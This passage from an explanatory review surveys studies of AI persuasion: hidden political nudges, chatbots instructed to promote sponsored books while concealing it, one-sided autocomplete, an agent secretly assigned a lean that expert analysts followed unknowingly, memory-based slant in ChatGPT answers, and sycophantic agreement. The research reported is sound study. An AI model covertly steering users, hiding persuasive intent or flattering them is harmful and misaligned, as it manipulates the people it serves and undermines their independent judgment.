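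If four-fifths of each weekly nudge's effect lasted until the next, as in the earlier example, the total after eight weeks would already be about 80% of its eventual level, so extending the trial to a year would add little. Even with no fading between periods, a shift of 0.034 SD every eight weeks would reach only about 0.22 SD after a year, well short of the effect of the single open conversation.

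### Moderation, reinforcement and a single policy

The trial's design also limits what it can show about polarisation. The chatbot always argued against the user's starting view. That is the inward push from the example of the divided town, so success would have brought the two sides closer together. With camps at 30 and 70 and an SD of 25, the hidden chatbot's effect would narrow the gap from 40 points to about 38. The open conversation's effect would narrow it to 22. (Applying one average shift to both camps is a simplification, since one side may have moved more than the other.)

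Many people fear something closer to the reverse, an assistant that tells each user a little more of what they already believe. Kalla did not test that, and the effect could be larger or smaller. A user is less likely to object to an argument they agree with, so the chatbot could make it more often and more boldly without arousing suspicion. But someone who already strongly supports a policy can't become much more supportive. In the UK study, participants who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for the average participant. That suggests a chatbot that reinforces users' views would shift them less in each open conversation. It is unknown whether the same holds for hidden nudges.

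A reinforcing chatbot could also affect polarisation without making anyone's views more extreme. If it supplied new reasons each time a user began to doubt, people who would otherwise have become more moderate might keep their existing views. To detect this, a trial would need a comparison group whose chatbot did not reinforce their views, and it would have to run long enough for some of that group to change their minds.

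The result on hidden persuasion so far also comes from only one economic policy, and it may differ for other issues. People may know less about a local planning dispute, which would leave more room for new information, or care more about abortion or immigration, which might make them quicker to notice a slant. The open experiments covered hundreds of issues, so their average does not depend much on any one of them.

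### What staying unnoticed costs

A shopping experiment helps explain why hidden persuasion might be weak. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A computer had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so they were no better on average than the rest, and people choosing without any influence would pick one about 20% of the time.

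Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book in four of the experiment's five groups. Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought were being promoted. The last column gives the share of those books that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

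| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing the sponsored books first had little effect, whether on a search page or in a chat. Telling the model to persuade had a large effect, an increase of about 41 percentage points over the 20% expected by chance. When the model also had to hide what it was doing, the increase fell to about 21 points.

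Neither persuasive chatbot in the table told people that it was promoting certain books, so both count as covert persuasion here. In the fifth group, the chatbot carried "Sponsored" labels and a warning, and people chose sponsored books nearly as often as they did with the unlabelled one. Hiding the aim therefore made little difference. The effect was smaller when the chatbot had to avoid looking like a salesman, because it then promoted the books with more restraint.

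Salvi and colleagues saw that restraint in the transcripts. The ordinary persuasive chatbot wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each of the others, while the concealing chatbot wrote only 29 more. The concealing chatbot also tailored its praise to the user less and largely avoided giving the unsponsored books flat, careless descriptions. Differences like these statistically accounted for over 90% of the gap between the two chatbots. The analysis can't prove that they caused it, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. But the result fits well with the information account of political persuasion, because a persuader that has to look balanced can't use as much of what works.

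The tactics most strongly linked to success are also the most relevant to slanted political answers. Warnings about the unsponsored books predicted success best, followed by dull descriptions of them. A chatbot asked about a road charge could similarly make the charge look good by saying little, and nothing memorable, about the alternatives, and no single sentence would look like an advertisement.

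Hiding the intent removed about half of the effect in the shop, whereas in Kalla's trial the hidden effect was less than a tenth of the open one. The shoppers had come to choose a book and had to discuss books with the chatbot, so all of them were fully exposed to its persuasion. They also had little reason to prefer one unfamiliar title to another, while the people in the political trial began with an opinion that the chatbot argued against. Fewer chances to persuade and firmer starting views in the political trial could together explain the rest of the difference, though a comparison between novels and economic policy is only suggestive.

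The effect in the shop was also fairly robust. After choosing a book, participants could exchange it for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. Learning the truth about the experiment lowered the share who kept it by only about 5 percentage points. But this was one session with a cheap product, and users who heard the same sales talk every week might become suspicious of it or come to trust it.

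### How many people would have the conversation

Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how many people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper on AI and the online information ecosystem, predicts that most people will still consume little political news and that public opinion will remain difficult to change lastingly.

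The average shift depends on how many people a message reaches as well as how far it moves them, as in the earlier example where one resident in twenty asked about the road charge. The laboratory experiments measure only how far it moves them. Outside the laboratory, a message can reach almost nobody or almost everybody, while persuasive messages differ much less in how well they work. A campaign might therefore gain more by doubling its audience than by switching to a better model.

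CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters in the 2026 US midterm elections, answer from material the campaign has supplied and sometimes try to change voters' minds. By the time of the report, Vector Political, a Democratic firm, had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or a little more than one per hundred messages. If each conversation had moved a voter by 3.9 points, the shift found in the American election experiment, the average gain would be about 0.05 points per message sent.

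The real figure could be higher or lower. More than one in a hundred voters may have replied, since some probably received several messages. But people who answer a campaign's texts may already be on its side. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, was struck by how readily people engaged, and 35,000 conversations is far more than a small team of volunteers could hold. It is reasonable to see these numbers as either large or small, because what a campaign can now do is a separate question from how much it changes the electorate.

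Hidden persuasion partly avoids the exposure problem because nobody has to agree to a political discussion. A shift of 0.85 points across all the users of a popular chatbot would move the average far more than a shift of 9 points in the one person in a hundred who replies to a text. Whoever controls a widely used assistant would therefore have an advantage over a campaign that has to find its own audience, which is the strongest reason not to dismiss a small hidden effect. However, the chatbot would have to push everyone in the same direction, which Kalla's did not do, and the true effect may be zero.

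*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on CITP Blog, which is run by a technology policy centre at Princeton University, reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election-related information, depending on how surveys ask. It also reports that 65% of Americans see AI-written summaries in search engines at least sometimes. These readers have not chosen to talk politics with a machine, but the static messages in the UK study suggest that text alone can persuade. However, most summaries concern other subjects, and few if any are written solely to persuade, as the study's messages were.

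Tadepalli (2026) makes a blunter sceptical case in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to a persuader better than the best humans, the effects should be visible, and he finds no evidence of them. This is a fair point against predictions of sudden mass persuasion, but it is weaker against small effects, which would be hard to separate from everything else that moves opinion during a campaign.

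It also assumes that campaigns are already using these systems seriously. Katie Harbath, a political technology consultant who formerly worked at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage". Limited use may partly explain why no effect was visible in 2026. To test open persuasion in a real election, a campaign would need to text a randomly chosen group of voters and compare all of them, including those who never replied, with voters it did not text.

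Even people who doubt that AI is very persuasive can worry about who controls the model. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts some of the largest political effects where governments influence AI development and their preferred account of events ends up in the models. Such a slant could affect answers on history, foreign affairs and the economy, giving a hidden persuader many more openings than Kalla's chatbot, which needed one economic policy to come up.

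## Assistants that suggest words and judgements during a task

An assistant that helps someone write about or analyse a policy can start persuading straight away because the user is already working on that policy, whereas Kalla's hidden persuader had to wait for users to bring up its subject. Suppose the resident is writing to the council about the road charge. They type "The charge would", and the assistant suggests "clean up the air around our schools" in grey text. They can accept the suggestion with one key press, but if they decline it they have to think of another ending.

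People who hear an argument can usually tell that someone wants to change their mind, but someone writing a letter with autocomplete is trying to finish it and probably judges a suggestion mostly by whether it fits. A one-sided suggestion needn't look suspicious, since letters to the council usually take a side. Autocomplete may therefore not have to be as subtle as the bookselling chatbot that had to hide its intent, though none of the experiments below tested this.

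### Autocomplete that favours one side

In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Participants then answered a survey about their own attitudes, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions in the posts. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say that they held the same opinion.

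The survey result matters more than the posts, because people can accept a suggested sentence for convenience without believing it. But people who have just written a post may give survey answers that match it, partly to be consistent.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) extended the method to political issues in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The Cornell-led team ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total, on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions. As participants wrote, an autocomplete system set to favour one side suggested continuations.

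Participants' writing and their attitudes in a survey afterwards both moved towards the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to about 12.5 points out of 100, somewhat more than the average effect of an open conversation in the large UK study and far more than the effect of Kalla's hidden chatbot. The conversion is rough, since people use a five-step scale differently from a 100-point one. Exposure probably explains much of the difference from Kalla's result, because every participant here wrote about the issue and took the survey straight afterwards.

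The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than pre-written arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The reasons given in the suggestions therefore can't easily explain the whole effect. The act of writing may have made the difference, but people may also have paid more attention to the suggestions, because a suggestion appears just when someone is looking for their next words, whereas a reader can skim a list of arguments.

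Most participants were unaware of the bias, and most thought the suggestions reasonable. A sentence in favour of the death penalty is a reasonable suggestion for someone writing about the death penalty. The suggestions are biased because they never include a sentence against it, and a writer who looks at them one at a time has little chance of noticing. Mor Naaman, the study's senior author, calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

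The team warned participants about the AI's bias either before or after they wrote, but this did little to prevent the shift. Particle.news describes the warnings as covering possible bias or misinformation. A warning of this kind may fail because it leaves the user to work out which way the system leans and how far to correct for it. Someone told to watch for misinformation may also look for false statements, which a slanted series of opinions need not contain. A warning after the task comes too late to change what the person wrote, so it could work only if they went back over their reasons.

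### Professional analysts and an agent with an assigned lean

Participants in an online writing experiment may not care much about their essays. Experts doing the kind of work they do for a living might be expected to hold out longer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a test of this by the company that makes the Claude models. The accompanying paper is by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

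In a study described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty specialists in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what, used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code on request. They estimated how well an advisory programme for farms had worked at a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. Another was whether to compare farms by their change over time or by their level of output after adjusting for other differences.

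For each choice, a coin flip decided which option a participant's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to concede if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that their agent had been assigned an option to favour.

The analysts' choices matched the agent's lean 86% of the time. A coin flip set the lean, so an agent with no influence would match about 50% of the time, even if every analyst preferred the same option. This means analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The match rate was fairly even across the four choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, gives 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for how to weight the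 data, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for which farms to cover.

Some analysts had already chosen an option before the agent argued for one. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

The coin should have made the agent agree and disagree with analysts' prior views about equally often, so analysts with a prior view sided with the agent roughly 77% of the time (the average of 60% and 94%). The overall rate was 86%, so those without a prior view must have sided with it more often than that. Forming a view first may therefore offer some protection, although analysts who formed one early may simply have known more. The researchers suggest that agents ask for the expert's opinion before giving a recommendation. Based on these figures, that would remove only a small part of the agent's influence.

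The agent was also randomly assigned a lean on the final recommendation, but it influenced that decision much less. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the study's main model, which adjusts for participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). By that stage analysts had a numerical estimate of the programme's effect and a threshold to compare it with, so the recommendation required less judgement.

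Yet the estimate itself depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the directions in which the agents leaned on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The study had only 50 people, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, it is a good example of small nudges adding up within an hour, through technical decisions that seem to have little to do with the conclusion.

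### What the analysts said afterwards

When analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of those who answered the final survey, 52% thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

Some of the 85% may have known where their reasons came from, since analysts who explain a method normally say why it suits the data, and few would add that their software suggested it. The 52% may also have been right about the recommendation, since the agent's direct push on it had a modest effect. Comparing analysts with each other gives stronger evidence that influence went unnoticed. Those who felt that the recommendation was their own had followed the agent about as closely as those who credited it with the leading role, Obozrevatel reports. Analysts were also similarly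 confident in their conclusions whether or not they had followed the agent closely, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. If these reports are right, asking experts how much an assistant influenced them reveals little about how much it did.

The experiment is also only partly about covert persuasion. The agent argued openly for its option, so analysts could see which one it favoured on each choice. They couldn't see that a coin flip had decided this, and they may have taken the preference for the agent's best technical judgement. As TecnoAndroid points out, following sound advice on a question with two good answers is not a failure of independence. The difficulty arises when the person who followed it, or someone reading their report, counts the result as a separate human judgement.

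The researchers deliberately made the leans strong to measure their effect. An ordinary assistant might mention both options, or lean only slightly, and have far less influence. The study covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the team registered its analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. This weakens the registration somewhat, though a flexible choice of analysis is unlikely to produce an effect of 72 percentage points.

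The agent may still have been worth using. Three of its 50 users made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 analysts who worked without it, and its users took a median of 65 minutes rather than 90. But those 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented mistakes.

### Why people take up the suggestions

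The autocomplete researchers' favoured explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe what they have argued. This fits their finding that suggestions changed attitudes more than pre-written arguments did. However, Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Those people can't have persuaded themselves by adopting the AI's sentences, but they may have been influenced by reading the suggestions or by having to think of a reply to them. Comparing people who accepted suggestions with people who didn't is also a weak test, because participants chose which group they were in. A better test would randomly assign people to type out a biased suggestion or only read it.

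Another possible explanation is that accepting a suggestion saves effort. This fits the analysts' behaviour well, since disagreeing with the agent meant working out a counter-argument on a point where either answer was acceptable. It fits the autocomplete results less well, because writers also adopted the suggested opinion in a later survey, where doing so saved them no effort.

Financial incentives also seem to make less difference than this explanation predicts. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. When an AI offered deliberately wrong suggestions, people said so much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced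 the effect only slightly.

The quiz results seem better explained by trust in the tool. Trust would also explain why analysts gave up positions they had already taken, since Claude Code is visibly good at the programming part of the job and people may assume its judgement is equally good. In the autocomplete experiments, however, a warning about bias didn't noticeably reduce the shift, as it should have if trust were the main cause. The warnings may have been too vague to reduce trust, or people may have distrusted the system in general but still found each suggestion sensible.

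Another explanation for the analysts' behaviour is less psychological. Experts often don't have a view on a technical choice until they reach it, and if they hear a good case for only one option, they will tend to pick it. The analyst experiment can't separate this explanation from trust or saved effort, because no group read the agent's arguments as plain text. The researchers also propose an agent that makes the case for both options, which would provide a test. If trust were the cause, people would still follow the agent's final recommendation.

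The main cause may well differ between the two settings. The autocomplete experiments measured attitudes, while the analyst experiment measured decisions, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or just went along. Giving the analysts a similar dataset a month later, without an agent, would help to show which, because someone who had been persuaded should choose the same method again.

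Neither study shows how long the influence lasts or what happens with repeated use. If the half-point shift from autocomplete faded as the effect of open conversations with GPT-4o did, about 0.2 points would remain after a month. Few people write about the death penalty every day, but the earlier formula can be extended to someone who does. If each day added half a point and 97% of the total shift remained the next day, the shift would level off at about 17 points. The scale is only 4 points wide, so the daily gains must shrink long before that, and nobody has measured how quickly.

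The closest evidence on repeated exposure comes from a much simpler task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system with a built-in bias. They changed their answer in about 33% of the rounds in which the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those in which it agreed. Working with the biased system also made participants' own judgements more biased. Judging faces is very different from judging political issues, and people with firm opinions on an issue should be harder to influence. But the result suggests that repeated exposure to a biased system can change how people judge for themselves, as well as lead them to copy its answers.

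### One assistant used by many people

The autocomplete shift appeared in participants of all political leanings. If everyone shifted by the same amount, opposing groups would stay just as far apart, as in the earlier example of the divided town. But an assistant whose suggestions favour one position could bring the groups closer, because people far from that position have more room to move towards it than people already near it.

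Suppose each resident moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant's position:

new view = old view + 0.1 × (assistant's position − old view)

The table applies this to two equal camps that start at 30 and 70 on the road charge. The ten-round rows assume that the effect does not fade between rounds.

| What residents use | Lower camp | Upper camp | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
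| One assistant at 80, one round | 35 | 71 | 36 | 53 |
| One assistant at 80, ten rounds | 63 | 77 | 14 | 70 |
| Separate assistants at 20 and 80, one round | 29 | 71 | 42 | 50 |
| Separate assistants at 20 and 80, ten rounds | 23 | 77 | 53 | 50 |

If everyone in the town uses the same assistant, the town becomes less divided and more favourable to the charge. A survey that measured only the gap between the two camps would show depolarisation, even though neither camp had listened to the other. If each camp instead uses an assistant that favours its own side, the same influence moves them further apart.

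The experiments on writing and analysis have not tested either outcome. In Anthropic's study, the analysts' agents had different leans, so the group had no common point to move towards. The narrowing is an inference from how strongly each person followed their own agent, and it also depends on the rule in the formula. To test it, a study would need to compare the spread of opinion among users of one shared assistant with the spread among people working alone.

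In expert work, a shared AI agent can make separate teams choose the same method more often. If five research teams were each equally likely to choose either of two defensible methods, all five would pick the same one about 6% of the time by chance. If they all used an agent with the same lean, and followed it 86% of the time, they would all agree about 47% of the time. That figure would be lower with a weaker lean. A council that commissioned five studies of its road charge might treat such agreement as five independent confirmations, when most of it came from one model.

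Some evidence suggests that models favour a narrow range of methods when they work alone. *AI "Errors"* (2026) had AI models repeat an exercise that 164 human teams had completed. The models' estimates varied much less than the humans' and, on complex tasks, differed systematically from them. The difference came mainly from the choice of statistical model. This is the combination of less spread and a different average in the table's second and third rows, although here the AI replaced the analysts rather than advising them.

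*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found more mixed results when it compared human analysts with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a question about immigration. Both agents used a narrower choice of countries than the humans, and their methods resembled each other's more than either resembled the humans'. But the agents usually made opposite choices on one important decision. Claude Code put the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving into the same statistical model, while Codex, like the human analysts, kept them separate. If a profession used both agents, its teams could split on decisions like this according to which agent they had bought.

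## Chatbot answers that lean by emphasis or by user

A writer or analyst can check an assistant's suggestions against a draft or dataset, but someone who asks a chatbot what a strike was about, or how tariffs have affected the country, often has nothing to check the answer against. The answer may lean the same way for everyone, or towards what each user already thinks. In the town with two camps, a lean common to all users would mainly move average opinion, while a lean towards each user's own side would move the camps apart.

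### Summaries that lean the same way for everyone

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested a common lean on 1,912 Americans. Each participant read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 people stopped work for five days, and of a 1968 campaign by student groups (the Third World Liberation Front) for university courses on the histories of students of colour. Some participants read Wikipedia's account, and the rest read one of three versions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All the versions were factually accurate.

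For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher, so any lean in that text was latent, meaning it came from the model's training. For the other two versions, they gave the model liberal or conservative opinions from survey data and had it write from that point of view. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can quickly add or change a prompted slant like this. Shu and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. A latent lean is usually less visible than that and can be difficult to remove.

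After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia | Groups that clearly moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal | None on its own |
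| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative | Conservatives |

The unrequested lean had half the effect of the deliberate liberal lean. It moved opinions by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, an effect roughly four times the estimate for Kalla's hidden chatbot when both are measured in standard deviations. However, everyone in this experiment read the slanted text and gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

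The comparison with Wikipedia can't show which text was neutral, because the result would look the same if Wikipedia leaned right and GPT-4o didn't lean at all. A supplementary analysis gives better evidence of a latent lean. In it, GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-framed summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, even when it wasn't instructed to act as a historian.

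It is less clear which readers the default version influenced. Its effect was detectable across all readers but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further statistical test moderately favoured no effect in each group. These findings are in tension because the overall effect is roughly an average of the three groups' effects, so if it is real, at least one group must have been influenced. The experiment was probably too small to show which.

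The deliberately liberal framing moved liberals by 0.21 points, moderates by 0.18 and conservatives by 0.19, so it shifted the average but barely changed the gap between liberals and conservatives. The deliberately conservative framing moved conservatives by 0.17 points and had no detectable effect on anyone else, which would widen that gap by about 0.17 points, or 0.2 SD. Giving everyone the same slanted text can therefore polarise them if it persuades only one side.

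Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own lean and produced less convincing text. Liberal readers may also have been harder to persuade on these two subjects. Comparing conservative summaries by several models, or by human writers, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

A chatbot prompted to take a political side can also change people's opinions in conversation. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a neutral, liberal or conservative chatbot without telling them that it might be biased. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden instructions, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat", to everything participants typed. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, a few chats were enough to alter political opinions. The topics included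 covenant marriage and the Lacey Act of 1900, which the researchers chose because few people have firm views on them. The effect may therefore be smaller on better-known issues.

According to the AlphaGalileo press release *AI's hidden bias*, the modest effects of slanted summaries "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Under the earlier assumption that 81% of a shift survives each week, a weekly push of 0.14 SD would level off at about 0.7 SD, a very large effect. But this requires every answer to push the same opinion, and a summary of a strike mainly affects views on strikes, while the next week's question may be about a war or a vaccine. The lean may also change over time. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the traits chatbots associated with US candidates shifted over time and that the answers were "sensitive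 to steering".

### The same questions with memory on and off

ChatGPT's memory feature lets it answer different people differently. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that the feature draws on details users have asked it to save and on information gathered from past chats. Users can switch the feature off.

Princeton CITP measured how ChatGPT's memory affected its political answers just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating each question mattered because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. Some questions asked for facts ("How have the tariffs affected the country?"), and others asked how to vote given a priority such as the cost of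 living.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory. An answer with memory and one without it differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers from the same setting did, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's party. The shift was 0.11 SD for Democrats and 0.08 SD for Republicans, though the Republican figure alone was not statistically significant. Most of the variation between a user's answers was unrelated to party. When the researchers compared answers with and without memory, the one with memory favoured the user's party by a point or more in 19% of comparisons, but it leaned the other way by that much in 14%, so a user comparing two answers could hardly detect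 such a small lean.

The lean was also hard to see within an answer. Judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. The sites ChatGPT cited were no more partisan with memory on, and its tone towards the candidates did not change. The emphasis does seem to have changed. For example, among Democratic users, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first, a count that doesn't depend on the judges, fell from 56% to 48% when memory was on.

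Any constant political lean in the AI judges would affect their ratings of both sets of answers equally and cancel out of the comparison. A larger problem is that the answers without memory were not completely impersonal, because a model can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. The audit may therefore underestimate the total effect of personalisation.

Princeton CITP repeated the audit about a week after the election with 167 users in the same states. Memory still changed the slant of answers by more than chance would (0.16 SD), but the lean towards the user's party was less certain, at 0.08 SD (p = .07). If there were no lean, a result at least that far from zero would occur about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff. This estimate is close to the first audit's, so the repeat gives little reason to think the lean disappeared. If the samples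 are independent, a rough pooling of the two estimates gives about 0.09 SD, with a margin of error of 0.06 or 0.07.

ChatGPT openly recommended candidates more often after the vote. When users asked whom they should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Half of those answers came with memory on and half with it off, so personalisation does not explain the change. ChatGPT may have treated a finished election differently or responded to the past tense of the questions.

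Princeton CITP describes both analyses as preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The audits did not test whether the answers changed anyone's views, so a 0.10 SD shift in the slant of an answer does not imply a 0.10 SD shift in opinion.

### Which lean does more to divide people

The slant a user receives can be split into a common part and a personal part:

slant = common lean + personal lean × side

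Here, side is −1 for a Democrat and +1 for a Republican. With equal numbers of each, the average contains only the common part. The difference between the parties is twice the personal lean, because the common part cancels out. In the first Princeton audit, this difference was 0.19 SD, or about 0.16 points on the judges' scale.

The lean common to all users seems to have been larger than the part that varied by user, at least on the news. Answers to a repeated set of news questions leaned Democratic by an average of 0.93 points before the election and 0.92 after it. If people responded equally to both parts of the lean, answers like these would shift average opinion nearly six times as much as they would widen the gap.

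That comparison depends on zero on the judges' scale being neutral. An accurate answer about a policy that went badly will favour the party that opposed it, and the judges' own leans do not cancel out as they do when memory settings are compared. The personal lean doesn't have this problem, because the question and the facts stay the same whoever asks. A difference in slant between answers to Democrats and Republicans must therefore come from something about the users or their past conversations.

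People may also respond more strongly to the part of a slant that is tailored to them. In the experiment on historical summaries, conservatives accepted the conservative framing and liberals did not. A slant may therefore be more effective when it reaches only people who already agree with it, although their views can't shift as far in that direction.

### Flattery or relevance

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them, may explain why answers lean differently for different users. Training on people's approval can encourage it, because people often rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception. That study covered everyday conflicts rather than political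 questions. But in the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, the chatbot drifted towards the user's view, and it drifted further when it had personal information about the user.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested ChatGPT and Grok for the same tendency. They had another language model play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and discuss immigration, vaccines and elections without stating an ideology. The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

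However, the simulated users had instructions to persuade the chatbot and to end the chat once they had succeeded or given up. Most people who ask ChatGPT about immigration don't spend the conversation trying to persuade it, so ordinary conversations probably produce less agreement than the 60% to 90% range found under this pressure. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in March 2026.

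A personal lean can arise without flattery. Suppose one resident has told ChatGPT about their child's asthma and another has told it about the van they drive for work. Both ask about the road charge. A helpful answer would cover air quality for the parent and the cost for the driver. Each answer would be more relevant than a standard one. But if parents worried about asthma tend to support the charge and van drivers tend to oppose it, relevance alone would tilt each answer towards the user's side.

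The Princeton results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit flattery, because emphasis changed and tone did not. One way to test it is to tell a model a user's party but nothing about their concerns. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, did something close to this by giving six models short, invented memories about a user and asking them about the midterms, with the search results held fixed. When a memory identified the user as a Republican, the models cited sources further to the right. Such a memory contains no personal priorities, so the kind of relevance in the asthma example can't easily explain the shift. Flattery may not explain it either, since a model might infer that a Republican would find those sources more useful.

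Princeton CITP found no such shift in sources when people used their own accounts, perhaps because real memories rarely state a person's politics so plainly. When participants asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them, it reported past conversations about politics or government for only 41% of them before the election and 50% after it. The average could therefore hide a stronger lean among people who often discuss politics with their chatbot. That group should grow if memories accumulate over several elections.

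Knowing about flattery may not fully protect people from it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical economics paper, models an AI that weighs both the accuracy of its advice and how the advice makes the user feel. Suppose such an AI tells a supporter of the road charge that results were "mixed" both when they were mixed and when they were bad. A supporter who takes this at face value will be too optimistic. One who knows about the flattery will not be too optimistic on average, but still can't tell whether the results were mixed or bad. In the model, people who underestimate the flattery let their political preferences distort their beliefs about facts. People who fully allow for it avoid this distortion but learn less.

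### What agreement does to people's views

The most direct evidence on reinforcement comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues that reports experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and another with one that questioned them. A third group's chatbot had no special instructions, and a control group chatted about dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

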